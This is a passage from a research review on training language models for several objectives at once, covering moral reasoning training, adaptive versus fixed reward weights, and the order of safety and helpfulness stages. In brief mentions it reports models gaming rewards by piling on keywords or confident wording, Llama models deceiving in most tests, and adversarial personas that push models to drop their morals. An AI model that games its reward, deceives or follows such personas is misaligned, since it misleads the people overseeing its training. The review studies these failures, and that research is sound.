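Here Qi is the total expected score under theory i for an action and what follows it, μi is the average across the available actions, and σi is the typical spread. In the example, both theories have a spread of 1.70, so diverting is chosen when their credences are equal, and multiplying one theory's scores by ten has no effect.

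Variance voting is close to GDPO's separate normalisation of rewards and has a similar weakness. Suppose an agent can only divert a trolley towards one person or let it hit five. If this is the only decision, an agent using variance voting diverts the trolley when its credence in utilitarianism is above 50 per cent. If we add a catastrophic option that scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under the deontological theory, the required credence rises to 89 per cent, even though neither theory favours the new option. This happens because the extreme score increases the spread of the utilitarian scores far more than that of the deontological ones. Similarly, one terrible response in a GDPO group can shrink the apparent differences among the others.

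Ecoffet and Lehman train their agent on many different credences, so a designer can change them later without retraining. They leave open how an agent might revise its own credences. *Accounting for Context* (2026) lets credences vary with the situation. Because the credences must still add up to one, lowering one theory's credence may raise the credence of another theory that the context does not affect.

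None of this justifies a schedule that moves from norms to principles. A credence should change because someone finds a better moral argument, not merely because training has reached step 1,000. A developer could still use such a schedule to help the model learn, but would need to choose the final weights on other grounds.

Weights can also come from people's preferences. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) learns a set of weights for each group of people with similar priorities. Each person compares pairs of behaviours, first on every value separately and then overall. The algorithm learns what each value means from the separate comparisons, and how much it matters to that person from the overall ones. It repeatedly assigns people to the group whose weights best predict their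 choices, then updates the weights and the scores for each value.

They tested the method on simulated people in two small environments. In one, 15 firefighters with five different sets of priorities balanced professional practice against saving lives at all costs. The method predicted 96.8 per cent of their preferences, compared with 92.2 per cent for an earlier algorithm. It found four groups in eight of ten runs and five in the other two. In a driving task with three values, the method predicted 90.8 per cent of preferences and the earlier algorithm 89.0 per cent.

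The method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means, which is less likely for "justice" than for "comfort". It also learns its weights from the priorities people already have. Most people reason at Stage 4, so these weights might never favour the principled reasoning that the staged proposal is meant to reach.

### Training on moral choices

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained a model to follow a particular moral theory and then tested it on new dilemmas. They started with 680 scenarios in which human annotators disagreed about which of two actions was better. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each scenario from a utilitarian, a deontological and a virtue-ethics perspective, and An and Du treated its choices as the correct answers. They kept the 171 scenarios in which the three theories led to different choices, using 119 for training and 50 for testing.

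They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in three separate runs, one for each theory, to avoid interference. The reward had two parts:

- The choice earned 3 points if it matched the theory and lost 1 point if it did not. An unclear choice lost 3 points.
- Each keyword associated with the theory earned 0.3 points, up to a total of 2.

The alignment score measures how strongly the model's choices favour one theory over the others, not the share of correct choices, and the three scores add up to one. Utilitarian training raised the utilitarian score from 0.207 to 0.964. Deontological training raised the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657 halfway through the run, and it then declined. Virtue training never raised the virtue score above its starting value of 0.586. The test prompts mentioned no theory, so the first two models had learned something that carried over to new cases. However, An and Du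 report each model's best score on the test scenarios at any point in training, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on fresh cases.

The keyword reward cannot make a wrong choice score higher than a right one, because a wrong choice can earn at most 1 point. But when every response makes the right choice, keywords alone can determine the training signal. For example, four correct responses that use two, three, four and five keywords score 3.6, 3.9, 4.2 and 4.5. GRPO's normalisation turns these small gaps into advantages from −1.34 to 1.34, so the model learns only to use more keywords. An and Du suggest adapting the weights on the two parts of the reward during training, and lowering one of them could help here. They did not test this, and because each run used a single theory, their results don't show how to balance several theories.

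### Training on moral arguments

The later phase of the proposal would reward good reasoning, which is harder to score than a choice. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind tested whether a model that argues better also judges better. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that the character in each could fulfil either of two duties but not both, which ruled out easy compromises.

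Gemma-4 4B wrote eight arguments for each dilemma from an assigned ethical perspective. The same model then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and training rewarded the winners. On a separate set of arguments where human preferences were strongest, the model chose the argument people preferred 93.3 per cent of the time, excluding cases where its choice changed with the order of the arguments.

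| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts a user's questionable framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive, but its judgement did not improve. It used "must" and "should" far more often, and the reward favoured these words more than any other stylistic feature the researchers measured. Two variants of the training, including one with artificial dilemmas, produced much the same pattern. Any curriculum that ends with a reward for principled argument could therefore teach a model mainly to sound sure of itself, even if the judge scoring the arguments agrees with people about which ones are good.

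*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) found a clearer benefit to behaviour. The models played the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. One version of the training added a reward for moral actions to the game's payoff. Another added a score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the quality of the model's moral reasoning, including whether the reasoning supported its action.

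Singh then tested the models on 205 everyday scenarios, such as deciding whom to serve first in a shop. In some tests, an adversarial persona told the model to ignore its morals. Each choice had a score from 0 to 1 for harm, deception and similar faults, so lower is better. The table shows results for Gemma-2-27B, averaged over five seeds. Adversarial personas had also appeared in a quarter of the training games for all three trained versions.

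| Training | Score without a persona | Average increase under personas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.175 |
| Random rewards | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Reward for moral actions | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| Reward for moral reasoning | 0.045 | 0.030 |

Random rewards barely helped, so exposure to the personas does not explain the improvement. The models remained vulnerable to personas that were named fictional characters. These raised the score of the model trained on reasoning to 0.167, compared with 0.280 for the untrained model.

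The reason the training worked is less certain. Gemma already cooperated in over 95 per cent of rounds, so the reward for moral actions applied in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Singh notes that any rare reward might have had some of the same effect. Singh did not test a judge that scored something other than morality, such as clarity, which would be a useful control for the reasoning reward.

The training made the 27-billion-parameter model harder to corrupt but worse at basic moral judgement. Its accuracy on 200 simple yes-or-no questions from the ETHICS benchmark fell from 78 to between 67 and 68 per cent. This loss matters for the order of moral objectives because most of the questions concern ordinary norms, which the first phase of a moral curriculum would teach. A curriculum would need to prevent the loss, perhaps by continuing to train on ordinary cases during the later phase. In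 separate runs without the adversarial personas, Llama-3.1-8B showed no such loss, but its gain in robustness was too small to be statistically reliable.

### Principled language and actual choices

A model may not need a curriculum to learn the language of moral principles. Kasat and colleagues gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the Heinz case, and collected more than 600 responses. Other language models classified each response by Kohlberg stage.

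| Stage | Model responses | Typical for people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 5% |

Even the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17. Asking the models to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no statistically significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They suggest that ordinary alignment training rewards talk of rights and dignity, and that models learn to talk this way without learning the reasoning behind it.

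Their most direct evidence is that some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that the researchers associated with Stage 3 or 4. For most models, reasons and choices matched fairly well, and the gap was smallest in large models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek R1.

But the same choice can follow from reasoning at different stages, as the Heinz case shows, so a model that gives a principled reason for obeying the law is not necessarily inconsistent. Kasat and colleagues also treat the similar scores across the six dilemmas as a sign that the models were not really reasoning, yet a person with firm principles might score the same on all of them. They concede that their argument may be partly circular, because Kohlberg's top stages resemble what alignment training rewards. They also did not check the classifications against human ratings.

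These objections weaken the case that models only imitate moral reasoning, but Kohlberg's stages are still a poor measure of progress because most models already score near the top. Endo's Llama models scored above 5.5 and still deceived in at least three quarters of the tests.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, give a more optimistic reply. They re-examined MoReBench, a benchmark in which philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. In their essays, leading models had covered only about 60 to 75 per cent of these points. Zhu and Lazar argue that this comparison is unfair, since nobody includes every relevant consideration in one essay, so they asked models to write the lists instead.

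Across 100 dilemmas, lists from three leading models covered 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the philosophers' points. In another comparison, lists from 11 models contained 2.26 times as many unique points as the philosophers' lists. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those criteria raised the scores of the models' original essays by an average of 18.4 points.

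This is good evidence that models can identify moral considerations, but weaker evidence that they can weigh them, which is the skill that the later phase of a moral curriculum should teach. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, covered 86.2 per cent of the points, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 83.6 per cent, even though Llama's essays scored far lower. The test may therefore mostly reward long, general lists. Zhu and Lazar also distinguish between listing considerations and organising them into a sound answer.

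Better reasoning may also change a model's choices in ways people would reject. *Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs* reports that reasoning can lead models to choose strictly by consequences or rules, sometimes compromising autonomy and privacy.

Another argument for higher-level moral training is that it might help with other tasks. Kim, Hong and Kim (2026), in *Do Morals Guide How LLMs Think?*, wrote prompts for different Kohlberg stages and used the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire designed for people, to check that the models responded as intended. They then tested the models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Prompts for higher stages tended to produce more reflective answers, and often better scores. However, the models received no moral training, and the higher-stage prompts may have helped simply by encouraging careful thought in general.

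## Do adaptive weights beat fixed ones?

Researchers had already debated whether adaptive weights beat fixed ones in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks, such as translating English into both French and Chinese. MGDA and several other adaptive methods became popular there before anyone tried them on language model alignment. In 2022, two groups compared these methods with fixed weights, and neither found that the adaptive methods were consistently better.

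### The precedent in multi-task learning

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared the plain sum of the task losses with MGDA and four other specialised methods. On three image datasets, no method consistently beat the plain sum when all of them used standard protection against overfitting. On one dataset with 40 tasks, the slowest method took about 35 times as long as the plain sum.

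They suggest that the specialised methods had looked better because those methods reduce overfitting. MGDA, for example, can stop well short of the lowest total loss. Stopping early is a common way to prevent overfitting, and a developer can also do it when training on the plain sum of the losses.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tuned the fixed weights instead of leaving them equal. They trained small models to translate English into French and a second language, using nine weightings and six learning rates for each pair of languages. The adaptive methods only reached trade-offs that some fixed weighting also reached, and in most runs their weights barely moved. One of the second languages, Romanian, had 610,000 training examples, against 41 million for French. For that pair, fixed weights of about 0.3 and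 0.7 did better on both languages than all the adaptive methods, which had settled near equal weights.

Equal weights can also be a poor choice. In a test on street scenes, one task's loss was ten times as large as the other's, and most of the best trade-offs gave the larger loss a weight below 0.2. The precedent therefore supports using tuned fixed weights.

### Why language models may be different

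Xin and colleagues studied only supervised learning and left reinforcement learning as an open question. Kurin and colleagues tested reinforcement learning on sets of 10 and 50 simulated robot tasks. Earlier papers had reported that PCGrad, which removes the conflicting parts of gradients, beat the plain sum. Once Kurin and colleagues normalised rewards better and stabilised training, the difference was no longer significant. This resembles the GDPO results, where better normalisation fixed some problems that others had blamed on the weights. On the 50 tasks, training took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad.

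But training robots differs from aligning a language model in two ways. Each robot task has its own situations and its own reward, whereas the rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness both score the same response. The robot experiments also stored and reused old attempts, whereas GRPO uses only fresh responses. If a reward for brevity makes long worked solutions rare early in training, the accuracy reward has few of them left to reinforce. The early weights could therefore affect what a language model can learn later. This gives adaptive weights a possible advantage that they lack in supervised learning, where a fixed dataset keeps its hard examples throughout training.

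### Nine methods on the same problems

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, by Yining Lu and Meng Jiang, compares nine methods on language models. Lu and Jiang also worked on one of them, the gradient-based rule of Lu and colleagues, labeled "Dynamic" in the comparison.

| Method | How it sets the weights |
|---|---|
| Linear | Equal and fixed |
| Lagrangian | Raises the weight on conciseness or clarity while its score is below 0.9 |
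| Tchebycheff | Favours objectives that are furthest below their best score so far |
| PAMA | Solves a simplified minimum-norm problem using rewards |
| Dynamic | Favours objectives whose gradients most improve the total |
| MGDA | Finds the shortest combination of the gradients |
| GradNorm | Balances gradient sizes, allowing for how fast each loss is falling |
| Nash-MTL | Solves a bargaining problem between the objectives |
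| FAMO | Favours objectives whose losses have just fallen least |

The main experiments used the same 500 competition problems as Lu and colleagues' earlier work, with 100 of them for testing, and the same pass-or-fail rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. Simple rules avoid the errors of a learned judge, but they can be easy to satisfy with a poor answer. A response passes for clarity if it has a marked final answer and two list items. The conciseness reward compares each response with the average length so far, so it gets stricter as responses shorten. When Lu and Jiang trained a model on conciseness alone, its responses shrank to about two tokens and it answered nothing correctly.

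An objective counts as suffering interference here if it falls from its peak by more than the usual noise and by more than 15 per cent of its range while another objective improves. With REINFORCE, accuracy on both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell by at least 0.10 from its peak under every method except PAMA, which barely learned the task. The worst fall was 0.42, under MGDA. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B, only the plain weighted sum caused interference. Its accuracy fell by 0.20 as its responses shrank to about 210 tokens. Seven of the eight adaptive methods improved all three objectives.

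The Qwen3 result seems to strongly favor adaptive weights, but it comes from single runs. When Lu and Jiang repeated the experiment with GRPO, the plain sum no longer caused interference on Qwen3, but accuracy still fell on the Qwen2.5 models under nearly every method.

The problem also occurred in larger models. In a different set of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, accuracy under Dynamic fell from 0.67 to 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 for Qwen3-8B. Results on other tasks also got worse under equal weights. Answers to programming problems shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and their pass rate fell from 0.565 to 0.424. News summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4.

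### What caused the fall in accuracy?

Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with a single objective, so Lu and Jiang also trained the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model on each objective alone. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Training objectives | Final accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.948 | 0.007 | 1,020 |
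| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal fixed weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 113 |
| All three, Dynamic | 0.361 | 0.994 | 0.949 | 112 |

Dynamic weights gave almost the same result as equal fixed weights. The model trained with equal weights on all three objectives dropped 0.141 from its peak, compared with 0.059 for the model trained on accuracy alone, so most of the drop came from combining the objectives.

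The failure with equal weights can also be read as a success, because equal weights treat a point of conciseness as worth a point of accuracy. In the table, the three scores add up to 2.32 with equal weights and 2.03 with accuracy only. (The conciseness scores are only roughly comparable, because each run measures length against its own average.) Few developers would want short wrong answers, but that is an argument for giving accuracy more weight from the start. Lu and Jiang tested no other fixed weights on these mathematics problems.

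### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang derive a "covariance law" to explain how the score on one objective can fall while the total score rises. The covariance of two scores is positive if responses that score high on one tend to score high on the other, and negative if they tend to score low on the other.

Let s be the weighted sum for a response and r its score on one objective. In an idealised training step of size η, each response's probability p becomes proportional to p exp(ηs). For small η, exp(ηs) is about 1 + ηs, so after rescaling the probabilities to add up to one,

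new p ≈ p (1 + η(s − average s))

Multiplying by r and adding up over all responses gives

change in average r ≈ η (average of r × s − average r × average s) = η Cov(r, s)

An objective therefore improves if its own score has a positive covariance with the weighted sum, and gets worse if the covariance is negative. With two objectives, the covariance for the first is

Cov(r1, s) = w1 Var(r1) + w2 Cov(r1, r2)

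where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation.

Suppose responses have graded scores for accuracy and conciseness. Accuracy has a variance of 0.04 and conciseness 0.20, and their covariance is −0.06 because shorter responses tend to be less accurate. With equal weights of 0.5, accuracy's covariance with the weighted sum is 0.5 × 0.04 − 0.5 × 0.06 = −0.01, so accuracy falls.

| Weight on accuracy | Accuracy's covariance with the sum | Conciseness's covariance with the sum |
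|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.010 | 0.070 |
| 0.7 | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| 0.8 | 0.020 | −0.008 |

Both objectives improve if the weight on accuracy is between 0.60 and 0.77. With two objectives, such a range exists unless one score is constant or the two scores are perfectly opposed.

The range can move during training because the variances and the covariance depend on the responses the model currently writes. If the variance of accuracy later falls to 0.02 and the covariance is −0.05, the range becomes 0.71 to 0.80, and a weight of 0.7, which used to improve accuracy, slightly reduces it. This is the clearest theoretical argument for changing the weights during training. But a fixed weight of 0.75 is inside both ranges and would have worked throughout. Adaptation becomes necessary only if the ranges stop overlapping and the developer needs every objective to improve at every step. Without that second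 requirement, the model can lose some accuracy at one point and regain it later.

GRPO's clipping drops part of the training signal, but Lu and Jiang prove that the improvement survives if the dropped part is small enough.

The law explained the experiments less well. With equal weights on an instruction-following test, "helpfulness", which was just a word count capped at 150, had a negative covariance on 42 per cent of training prompts and did decline. But on the mathematics problems, accuracy had a negative covariance on almost none of the prompts and still fell from 0.50 to 0.36. The gradients for different objectives also mostly agreed slightly or were unrelated, so there may have been little conflict for gradient-conflict methods to resolve.

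Lu and Jiang say the mismatch arises because the law describes only one step. That can't be the whole explanation, because a series of small improvements should still add up to an improvement. The idealised step also changes each prompt's responses separately, whereas a real update changes a network that all prompts share. For example, on a problem that the model always gets wrong, the accuracy reward is the same for every response, so its covariance is zero. The conciseness reward is still highest for the shortest wrong answer, and training on it could also shorten responses to problems that the model needs more space to solve.

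### COVER

Lu and Jiang turn the law into a method called COVER, which raises an objective's weight when its covariance is too low. After each training step, the algorithm does the following:

1. For each objective, it measures the covariance between the rewards and the advantages that training has just used, including the effect of clipping.
2. It updates a moving average of that covariance to reduce noise.
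3. It subtracts the average from a target. If the average is above the target, the shortfall is zero.
4. It multiplies the objective's weight by exp(0.05 × shortfall).

When the covariance is 0.2 below its target, COVER raises the weight by about 1 per cent. With a positive target, it can raise the weight before the covariance turns negative. The weights never go down, although an objective's share of the total falls when another weight rises. COVER needs no separate gradients, so it adds very little training time.

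The table shows how the target for accuracy affected the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model, averaged over three seeds.

| Target for accuracy | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Conciseness | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal fixed weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15, the default | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 |
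| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 |

The default target did not improve results. A target of 0.40 raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435 and reduced the drop from 0.149 to 0.101, but the answers became over 60 per cent longer. The difference in final accuracy is about 2.5 times its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive with three seeds.

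The covariance was usually between 0.05 and 0.16 and never reached the higher targets. COVER therefore raised the weight on accuracy at every step, much as a preset schedule would have. The gain may come from giving accuracy more weight, in which case a fixed weight of 0.6 or 0.7 might have worked as well.

Lu and Jiang ran a control of this kind only on the instruction-following test. They fixed the weights at COVER's averages for a whole run, and also tried two weightings that favoured helpfulness.

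| Weights on helpfulness, instructions and conciseness | Helpfulness | Instructions followed | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 (COVER's averages) | 0.764 | 0.676 | 0.863 |
| 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.954 | 0.626 | 0.923 |
| 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 |
| COVER | 0.729 | 0.714 | 0.890 |

COVER followed more instructions than a run with weights fixed at COVER's averages (0.714 against 0.676), and Lu and Jiang conclude that the timing of the changes matters. But the standard deviations are about 0.02, and COVER's lead over equal fixed weights is only 0.02. The two weightings that favoured helpfulness beat COVER on two of the three objectives, so the best method depends on how much the developer values each objective.

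COVER also does not reliably distinguish a finished objective from a neglected one, because both have a low covariance. In one test, the harmlessness score was already 0.999 before training, but COVER still raised its weight at every step, until it reached about 70 per cent of the total. This did no visible harm, because the harmlessness scores hardly varied.

COVER adjusts the weights too slowly when an objective collapses quickly. In the news summaries, the score for covering the source's main points fell by almost half within ten steps, while its share of the weight rose only from 33 to 35 per cent. COVER did better on programming problems, where the pass rate declined more slowly. It cut the drop from 0.141 to 0.090, again with longer responses.

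The best target also varied between models. For Qwen2.5-7B, a target of 0.10 worked most reliably, although it made no difference for the smaller model. With a target of 0.40, the average drop over the first 210 steps was larger than with equal weights. A developer who adopts COVER to avoid tuning weights may have to tune targets instead.

### Why the model matters

Under the same training procedure, accuracy fell on Qwen2.5 and usually rose on Qwen3. Lu and Jiang explain this by how strongly training pulls each model towards the best response, meaning one that is correct, clear and short. They prove that training makes steady progress if the pull stays strong whenever the model is short of the best possible score. The pull depends on three things:

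- How likely the model already is to write the best response. Training can't reinforce a response that the model never produces.
- How high that response scores on the weighted sum.
- Whether the changes that would make each of its tokens more likely reinforce each other or cancel out.

If a model often writes short wrong solutions but almost never short correct ones, training can settle on short wrong answers because they earn two of the three rewards. If a stronger model sometimes earns all three, training can reinforce those solutions instead.

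This explanation is plausible, but the proof does little to support it. The guarantee holds only if the model gives one particular response a substantial probability. For a solution of several hundred tokens, the probability of any exact wording is close to zero, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that the quantities in the proof require too much computation for large models, and they did not measure whether those quantities differ between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

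A simpler possibility is that Qwen3-8B kept its accuracy because its responses remained long enough to work out the answer. After training, they were still about 650 tokens long, while those of the other four larger models had shrunk to about 100. Whatever the cause, a weighting method that works on one model may not work on another.

### How fixed weights combine the objectives

Results with fixed weights also depend on how the training combines the objectives. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. Their method, MAH-DPO, gives each objective its own output layer on top of a shared network. Each layer is trained only on its own objective's preference pairs, so pairs from different objectives don't conflict within a layer.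 The objectives have equal weights in training, and the model averages the layers' outputs when it writes a response.

The table compares this approach with ordinary DPO on all the pairs pooled and with MODPO, which applies fixed weights within a single output layer. Learned reward models scored the responses, and each figure is an average of three runs. The last two columns come from a version of the experiment that used only data where helpfulness and honesty conflicted.

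| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness, conflicting data | Honesty, conflicting data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.189 | 0.580 | 0.304 |
| Pooled DPO | 0.604 | 0.306 | 0.201 | 0.340 | 0.073 |
| MODPO | 0.618 | 0.348 | 0.233 | 0.613 | 0.339 |
| MAH-DPO | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.248 | 0.612 | 0.353 |

On the full data, all three methods improved every objective. On the conflicting data, pooled DPO made the model much worse on both objectives, while the other two methods still improved both. None of these methods changes the weights on the objectives during training, so some conflicts that seem to call for adaptive weights may only need a better way of keeping the objectives separate. However, an MAH-DPO model with two output layers took about 13 per cent longer to respond.

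### What a fair test needs

A fair test would compare adaptive weights with the best fixed weights found with the same effort. Most of the comparisons above, including those behind the small gains for SAW and SPARD, used equal weights as the baseline. Beating that baseline shows only that equal weights were not the best choice.

Learning rates need tuning as well. Xin and colleagues simulated the common practice of trying only three widely spaced learning rates. The choice of those three caused six to seven times as much spread in the results as the random seed did. Running several seeds therefore doesn't correct a comparison in which one method happened to get a better learning rate. They suspect that poor tuning explains why published error rates for MGDA on the same 40-task image dataset range from 8.25 to 10.82 per cent. In their own tests on that dataset, the plain sum had an error rate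 of 9.23 per cent and MGDA 9.53.

Comparing methods still requires several seeds. In one run on the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model, COVER's accuracy fell by 0.04 from its peak, compared with 0.14 for equal weights, but the advantage disappeared in the average over three seeds at the default target. A standard calculation, using the spread between seeds that Lu and Jiang report for final accuracy, gives about 25 runs per method for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of three points. Few groups can do that many runs, so differences of a point or two between methods will usually remain uncertain.

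Adaptive and fixed weights should also get the same computing budget, including tuning runs. In Xin and colleagues' translation experiments, computing separate gradients cut the training speed from about 12 steps a second to 5. A model with four times as many layers, trained with fixed weights, ran at about that slower speed and gave better trade-offs between the languages. But finding good fixed weights took 54 runs for each pair of languages, and the number of possible weightings grows quickly with more objectives. An adaptive method that reached a similar result in one or two runs would be valuable even if it never beat the best fixed weights.

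Finally, the test should compare the full set of trade-offs each method produces. In the translation experiments, the best adaptive method changed from MGDA to PCGrad as Chinese counted for more in the final score, although well-chosen fixed weights matched or beat both throughout. A ranking based on a single average can therefore depend more on how that average weights the objectives than on the quality of the training.

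## Does the order of objectives matter, and do stages make training more stable?

If each stage of training has a single objective, the developer no longer needs weights. The order and length of the stages determine the balance between objectives instead, since a long final stage on harmlessness can outweigh all the earlier training. Researchers have tested how well the model retains the first objective after the second stage, and whether reversing the order gives a better model.

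### Two objectives in both orders

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), Bhandari, Fay and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then on another. They tried both orders on each of four datasets. The model from the first stage became the reference for the second, but they compared every result with the original Llama. Accuracy in the table is the percentage of test pairs on which the model favours the better response more strongly than the original did, so 50 means no net change.

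| Dataset | First objective, then second | First, after stage 1 | First, after stage 2 | Second, after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 67.0 | 61.4 | 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 66.1 | 55.4 | 59.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, coherence | 86.1 | 80.1 | 59.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, verbosity | 66.0 | 57.0 | 83.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 95.6 | 95.9 | 58.7 |
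| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 67.3 | 57.4 | 95.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following, honesty | 85.1 | 87.8 | 86.0 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, instruction-following | 82.4 | 84.1 | 87.9 |

On HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2, the second stage partly undid the first in both orders. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness persisted after helpfulness training, but helpfulness fell from 67.3 to 57.4 per cent after harmlessness training. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the harmlessness data, in which many pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer. On UltraFeedback, training on each objective also improved the other. Training on instruction-following alone had already raised honesty to 84.3 per cent.

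Reversing the order changed the finished models much less than these losses suggest. On PKU-SafeRLHF, putting harmlessness first gave final scores of 95.9 for harmlessness and 58.7 for helpfulness, while putting helpfulness first gave 95.4 and 57.4. Across all four datasets, the largest difference between the two orders was 3.8 points, for verbosity. With one training seed and at most 1,000 test pairs per objective, differences of this size could be due to chance.

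The final scores are close because helpfulness also suffers when it is trained second. It reached 67.3 per cent on PKU-SafeRLHF when training started from the original model, but only 58.7 per cent after harmlessness training. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* uses the term rigidity for this effect, in which one stage limits what the next can learn. A researcher who measured only forgetting would miss it and wrongly conclude that putting harmlessness first has no drawback.

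The size of the loss also depends on the measure. While helpfulness accuracy fell on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average margin by which the model favoured the more helpful response rose from 0.62 to 1.23. Both can happen at once, for example if the margins on three pairs go from 1, 1 and 1 to 5, −0.5 and −0.5. The average then rises from 1 to 1.33, while the share of positive margins falls from 100% to 33%. A developer who looked only at the average would miss that two of the three pairs got worse.

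### Forgetting without opposing gradients

Bhandari and colleagues tested whether forgetting occurs because the second objective pushes directly against the first. They compared the gradients of the two objectives during the second stage and found them almost perpendicular, even where forgetting was worst. The average cosine of the angle between the gradients ranged from −0.007 to 0.028 across the eight runs, where −1 means opposed and 0 means perpendicular.

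If two gradients have the same length and a cosine of −0.007, a small step that improves the new objective by one unit worsens the old one by only 0.007. In the HH-RLHF run with that cosine, the helpfulness margin fell by 0.50 while the harmlessness margin rose by 0.97. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the drop in helpfulness has an indirect cause, such as gradual model drift or the absence of examples from the old objective.

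The evidence is limited because the researchers took only five to eight measurements in each run, covering a small set of added parameters, and noise in a small batch pulls the measured cosine towards zero. But if the finding holds, methods that remove conflicts between gradients would have little to correct in staged training. Mixing some of the earlier examples into the second stage would be a more direct remedy.

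### Safety training in agents

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested the order of objectives on models that act through simulated tools. The 144 tasks are mostly legitimate requests that could go wrong. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't say by how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it, scoring 1 out of 3 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

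Plaut trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on each followed by the other, and on the average of the two scores. The persistence of safety is

(safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

where "both stages" means safety and then helpfulness. If safety training alone gave a score of 2.5, helpfulness training alone gave 1.5 and the two stages together gave 2.34, persistence would be 0.84. That was the actual average, at both strengths of the penalty for leaving the reference model. Individual models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. When safety training came second, the persistence of helpfulness averaged only 0.11 and 0.04.

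This matches the pattern on PKU-SafeRLHF but differs from earlier research on chat models, in which even harmless fine-tuning data could weaken refusals. The results don't contradict that research, because Plaut's tasks mostly call for caution instead of refusal and the models did poorly on safety before the experiment. Plaut could not rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

No order gave a clearly better combination of safety and helpfulness. Across all training runs, gains in one came with roughly proportional losses in the other, and a straight line explained 77 per cent of the variation. The order determined where a model ended up on that line. Training on both scores together produced a model that fell on the same line.

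The training data contained better strategies. An agent that uses its tools to find a safe approach and then completes the task can score 3 for both safety and helpfulness. GPT-5.1, whose attempts supplied some of the data, averaged 2.51 for safety and 2.60 for helpfulness. However, Plaut kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and far fewer pairs differed by that much in the combined score. Joint training may have failed because it had too little data.

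### Separate subspaces for each objective

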